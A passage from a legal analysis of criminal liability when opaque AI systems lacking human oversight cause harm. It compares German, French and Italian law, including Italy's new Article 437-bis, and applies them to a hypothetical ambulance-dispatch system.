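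In German courts, the prosecution can answer this by showing that the patient would have lived longer, even if he would not have recovered. A cardiologist may be certain that the man would have survived the night without being certain that he would have survived the month. Since a 2002 judgment on a doctor's liability, Italian courts have asked whether the evidence in the particular case rules out other explanations. They set no fixed percentage, so 80% might be enough in one trial but not in another.

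The last element is personal fault, which requires that the defendant could have acted properly given their own knowledge and abilities. A junior programmer who built the dispatcher's screen exactly as specified, and had no say in the specification, probably could not have done so.

| Element | Override missing | Override present, but the code is opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Clear breach of Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Depends on how much explanation the Article requires |
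| Foreseeability | Obvious from the design | Disputed, unless tests or reports showed the errors |
| Causation | Wrong code delayed the ambulance | The same, if the dispatcher left the code unchanged |
| Avoidability | Mainly a medical question | Also whether better information would have changed the dispatcher's mind |
| Personal fault | Whoever approved the design | Whoever released it without adequate testing |

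### The leather spray case

The Bundesgerichtshof's best-known judgment on dangerous products shows that managers can be guilty even if nobody understands why the product is dangerous. From late 1980, people who had used a German company's leather sprays reported coughing, fever and breathing problems, and some had fluid in their lungs. The company investigated but could not find a harmful ingredient. At a special meeting in May 1981, the managers decided against a recall unless further tests revealed a real fault. The company kept selling the sprays, and more users fell ill.

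In July 1990 the court largely upheld the managers' convictions. It did not require proof of which substance was responsible, because the trial court had ruled out every other explanation for the illnesses. Legal scholars have criticised this reasoning because science had not established that the sprays could cause such harm. The court also held that the managers had a duty to recall the product even if they had not been careless when they first sold it. No manager could escape liability by arguing that the others would have outvoted him, because each had to do everything he reasonably could to bring about a recall.

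Suppose dispatchers using an opaque AI system report 30 heart attack calls with code 4 or 5 in two months, and the software company's engineers cannot find the cause. The managers could not wait for an explanation of the model before acting. If an expert could rule out bad phone lines and typing errors, the prosecution could prove causation without explaining the model.

### How opacity can excuse or incriminate

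Opacity helps a defendant who could not have expected a particular failure. An emergency system might handle thousands of test calls well and then misclassify callers with one rare speech disorder, for a reason no one can reconstruct. If careful testing would not have revealed the problem, the harm was hardly foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, an article on American law, warn that an AI system's autonomy can shield its developers and users in this way by obscuring what they foresaw and intended. They suggest that courts examine a system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. This would suit Article 14, since people decide whether a system has an override even when they cannot explain what its model does.

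A system's opacity can also be the reason for a conviction. German courts have long held that a person can be careless by taking on a task they know they cannot master, as when a doctor attempts an operation beyond their skill. Doing their best once the operation has begun is no defence. A manager who puts a system in charge of ambulances, knowing that no one can understand its decisions or stop them, may already be careless in doing so. If so, the fact that the details of a later failure were unforeseeable need not excuse anyone, because the danger was that some such failure would happen and nobody could intervene.

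Not every release of an opaque model is a potential crime. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown what the drugs do and patients can stop taking them. A provider has a similar defence if it tests the system widely, limits it to calls like those in the tests and gives the dispatcher a working override. Omitting any of these safeguards weakens the defence, and it is hard to see what would remain of it without all three.

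### When knowledge becomes intent

Intentional crimes carry much longer sentences than negligent ones, and a person can commit them without wanting anyone to be harmed. In German law, a person acts intentionally if they recognise harm as a real possibility and accept it. Someone who recognises the same possibility but seriously trusts that the harm will not happen is only negligent.

The courts convicted the leather spray managers of negligence for injuries that occurred before their meeting. By the end of the meeting, the managers knew that users were falling ill and chose to keep selling the spray, so for later injuries they were guilty of intentionally causing bodily harm.

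Italy's courts were more reluctant to find intent in a case about seven workers who died after a fire at ThyssenKrupp's steel plant in Turin in 2007. The managing director had postponed fire safety work because the plant was due to close. The trial court convicted him of intentional homicide and sentenced him to 16 and a half years. The appeal court found only negligence, made more serious by his awareness of the danger, and Italy's highest court agreed in 2014. His final sentence was nine years and eight months. The highest court considered it useful to ask, among other things, whether the defendant would have acted the same way had he been certain of the deaths.

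The managers of an AI provider will usually pass that test. If they left out the override because they believed that faster dispatch saves more patients than it kills, they trusted in a good result, however unfounded that trust was. But if someone had warned them in an internal email that the system would miss about one heart attack in six, and they had replied that compensation would cost less than a redesign, a prosecutor could argue that they had accepted the injuries to save money. Intent to kill would still be hard to prove, because German courts set a high threshold for it.

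### Engineers, managers and overseers

Managers are the most likely defendants because they decide whether to release or withdraw a system. An engineer is at risk mainly for their own work, for example if they falsified a test or told the managers that a stop button worked when it did not. An engineer who warned the managers in writing and was overruled has a good defence, but the same warning makes the managers' position worse.

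French law makes it harder to convict the individuals who worked on a system than the company that made it. A person who caused a death only indirectly, as a system's designer normally does, is guilty of negligent homicide only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk they could not have been unaware of. A company can be guilty through ordinary carelessness, so a French court could convict the software company and acquit everyone who worked on the product.

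Overseers are at risk of criminal liability because they are present when the system causes harm. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving. The system alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the crash.

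Police concluded that Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. The safety board named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. In 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for charging the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

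The result fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, though Vasquez had a working brake pedal and was not watching the road. A European prosecutor would have more reason to investigate the provider if a law like Article 14 required that people be able to oversee the system effectively. Article 14 itself would not apply to a self-driving car, which vehicle approval law covers separately.

### France's rules for automated driving

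France settled who is responsible in 2021, before such a crash had happened there. While an automated driving system controls a car in line with its conditions of use, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally responsible for what the car does. If the car kills or injures someone during that time, the manufacturer is criminally liable for negligent homicide or injury, provided the prosecution proves that the manufacturer was at fault.

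The driver becomes responsible again after taking back control, or after failing to do so within the time the system allows. If the manufacturer sets that time too short for a driver who has been reading to respond, the driver becomes responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. The prosecution could argue that the manufacturer was at fault for choosing an unrealistic period.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, gives the person in the driver's seat a similar immunity. It also makes it a crime for companies to withhold or falsify safety information about their vehicles, with heavier penalties if someone is killed. No comparable French or British rule protects people who oversee hiring tools, medical software or ambulance dispatch.

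### Italy's offence of omitting oversight

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, instructed the government to create new criminal offences for AI. While the law was still a bill, the Senato, Italy's upper house, described these offences as centred on failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. The provision, now Article 24(5)(b), covers intentional and negligent omissions, but only those that create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to state security. A parliamentary opinion published by the Camera dei deputati, the lower house, objected that the provision did not set the type or maximum of the penalties.

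The government has since used this power. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that Legislative Decree 160/2026 took effect on 30 September 2026 and added Article 437-bis to the Criminal Code. Troccoli's *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano i primi reati specifici* (2026) calls it one of the first laws of its kind in Europe. Anyone who endangers someone's life or safety by failing to adopt technical safety or human oversight measures for a high-risk system faces one to five years in prison, or two to eight years if state security is at risk. Tampering with a high-risk system carries two to ten years, depending on the danger.

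Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, analyses the offence in the draft that the government sent to parliament. Under the draft, a missing safeguard was a crime only if it led to a concrete danger. Nobody had to be hurt, so the prosecution did not have to prove that the safeguard would have prevented an injury. The draft also punished gross negligence, with a sentence between a sixth and a third lower than for intentional offences. The government took this threshold from the rules on medical liability so that ordinary technical mistakes would not be crimes.

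Judges will have to decide which measures were adequate. In *AI*, a newspaper article on the June 2026 draft, Piva argues that they should consider the kinds of malfunction the measures were meant to prevent, not what would in hindsight have stopped the one that occurred. For gross negligence, Piva expects them to look at the defendant's role, how thoroughly the system was tested and how new the technology was. Novelty could help a defendant, because nobody could know every weakness of a new kind of model, or hurt them, because a careful company would test such a model more.

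The government changed the text before adopting it. According to Rinaldini, the final version contains a separate rule for professional users who intentionally fail to adopt human oversight measures. If that is the only way a deployer can commit the offence through poor oversight, a hospital that carelessly gives its staff no time to check a system cannot be prosecuted under Article 437-bis, though it could still be prosecuted for negligent homicide.

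The offence is in force more than a year before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. A defendant charged in early 2027 could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet and that nobody is obliged to provide human oversight. Article 3(5) of Law 132/2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025) supports this argument because it provides that the law creates no duties beyond those in the AI Act. The prosecution could answer that the offence uses only the Act's description of high-risk systems and sets its own duty. The defence has the better argument, since courts must not interpret criminal laws broadly against the accused.

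NT+ Diritto adds that the decree helps victims in civil cases by giving them access to the system's technical documentation, a presumption that the breach caused their damage, and a direct claim against the defendant's insurer. Italy has therefore adopted much of what the Commission's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have required throughout the EU.

### Punishing the company

The three largest countries of the EU treat companies very differently.

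| Country | Can a company commit a crime? | What the prosecution must show | Penalty after a negligent death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No, but it can receive a regulatory fine | A senior person committed an offence or failed to supervise staff | Up to several million euros, or more to remove the profit |
| France | Yes | A body or representative of the company committed the offence on its behalf | Up to €225,000, or €375,000 for a deliberate breach of a specific safety duty |
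| Italy | Formally no, but a criminal court can impose penalties under Decree 231/2001 | Someone in the company committed a listed offence in its interest or to its advantage | For Article 437-bis, about €155,000 to €1.55 million, and possible bans |

Italy's Decree 231/2001 covers only the offences it lists. It includes negligent homicide only if the defendant broke workplace safety rules, so until this autumn a company would not have faced penalties under the decree for a patient's death. The list now includes Article 437-bis. Rinaldini explains that a court can also suspend a company's licences, exclude it from public contracts and subsidies, or forbid it to advertise, but cannot close the business. For a firm that sells only to public ambulance services, exclusion from public contracts might have nearly the same effect as closure.

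The prosecution must also show that the company stood to gain. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* gives examples such as saving on safety controls and staff, or launching sooner. A company that left out human oversight to save money meets this condition almost by definition. Outsourcing the technology does not automatically protect the company.

Italian courts can punish a company even if nobody can identify the individual offender. The company can defend itself by proving that it had adopted and applied suitable internal controls. Rinaldini thinks liability without an identified offender will matter for AI, because so many people inside and outside a company share the work of developing, configuring and supervising a system. German authorities can also fine a company without naming the person at fault, if they establish that it must have been someone in a senior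 position.

### Whether the duty is too vague to punish

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and national constitutions require criminal law to define in advance what it forbids. Article 14 requires oversight that is "effective", "commensurate" with the risks and "appropriate and proportionate", and lawyers still disagree about whether it permits inscrutable models. A provider could fairly argue that its engineers could not reasonably have known they were committing a crime.

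The objection is weak in a prosecution for negligent homicide, because that offence does not depend on Article 14 and has always relied on a general standard of care that courts work out case by case. The European Court of Human Rights also accepts that professionals may have to take legal advice to find out what the law requires of them. It held this in 1996 in the case of a French supermarket manager who had sold medicines without a licence.

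Italy's offence is more vulnerable because the missing oversight measure is itself the crime. In a similar debate about employers, De Blasis, in *“Uso” e “abuso” dell’art. 2087 c.c. come fondamento della responsabilità penale*, criticises courts for using a general clause on workplace safety as an "empty" standard of negligence. A court that asks only whether the oversight was "necessary" could make the same mistake and infer from the accident that a measure was missing. Rinaldini fears that a broad reading of the offence would amount to strict liability, which the Italian constitution does not allow in criminal law.

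Other countries would have to draft such an offence carefully. In 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a criminal provision on beef labelling because it let a ministry decide which breaches of EU rules would be crimes. In France, a deliberate breach of a safety rule increases the penalty for negligent homicide only if the rule is specific and leaves no room for personal judgement. Article 14(1) would probably fail that test, but the two-person check in Article 14(5) would be much more likely to pass, because everyone can tell whether a second person confirmed the match.

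Article 14's vagueness matters less when a system that sends ambulances has no override or stop function, since no reasonable reading of the article allows that omission. If the dispute is about how much an explanation should have contained, a criminal court ought to acquit unless the defendant knew that overseers were missing dangerous errors.

### Charges in the emergency-call case

The managers who approved the emergency system without an override would be the most likely to be convicted. They breached a clear duty, a delayed ambulance was foreseeable, and the dispatcher can testify that he or she would have raised the priority. In Germany, a conviction for negligent homicide would depend on whether doctors can say that the man would have lived longer if the ambulance had come sooner. In France, the prosecution would have to show a deliberate breach or a serious fault, and sending ambulances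 by a code that nobody can correct looks like a serious fault.

In Italy the managers would also face charges under Article 437-bis, which clearly applies to a system that went on sale in January 2028. They chose to leave out the override, but to convict them of intent, the prosecution would have to prove they knew this endangered patients. If it could not, gross negligence would be the natural alternative, assuming the final text kept it. A judge could also penalise the company under Decree 231.

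The charge would be weaker if dispatchers could override the system but saw only the code it assigned. Much would then depend on what the managers knew. If they had tested the system on recorded heart attack calls before the launch and seen it assign code 4 or 5 to many of them, they knew that dispatchers would regularly face dangerous errors without warning. If they had not run this test, the prosecution could argue that a careful company would have. If they had run it and found nothing unusual, they should be acquitted.

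The likely defendant at the ambulance service is the director who put the system into use. As in a civil claim, relying on the CE marking would not excuse the director for overlooking the missing override, though it might excuse them for missing a hidden fault in the model. The director's position would be far worse if dispatchers had already complained, because the service should then have suspended the system under Article 26(5).

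Whether the ambulance service itself can be punished depends on the country. France exempts the state from criminal liability, but not a public hospital that runs an ambulance service. Italy's Decree 231 does not apply to the state, local authorities or public bodies that carry out no economic activity, so a public ambulance service in Italy could probably not be punished.

The dispatcher should not be convicted for failing to change a code they could not change, since criminal law does not punish people for failing to do the impossible. They still had to do what they could, such as alerting a supervisor or telling the caller to get a neighbour to drive him to hospital. A dispatcher who suspected a heart attack and did nothing could be charged for that omission. In 2024 a court in Strasbourg gave a one-year suspended sentence to an emergency operator who had mocked and sent no help to a young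 woman with severe stomach pain, who died the same day.

A dispatcher who had an override and did not use it would be in a position closer to Vasquez's. If the dispatcher had heard the man describe his symptoms and was watching a film, they might well be guilty of negligent homicide. A dispatcher who took over halfway through the call, more than ten hours into a shift, and saw only the code, a 4, would have a good defence, because a careful person with the same information might also have left it unchanged.
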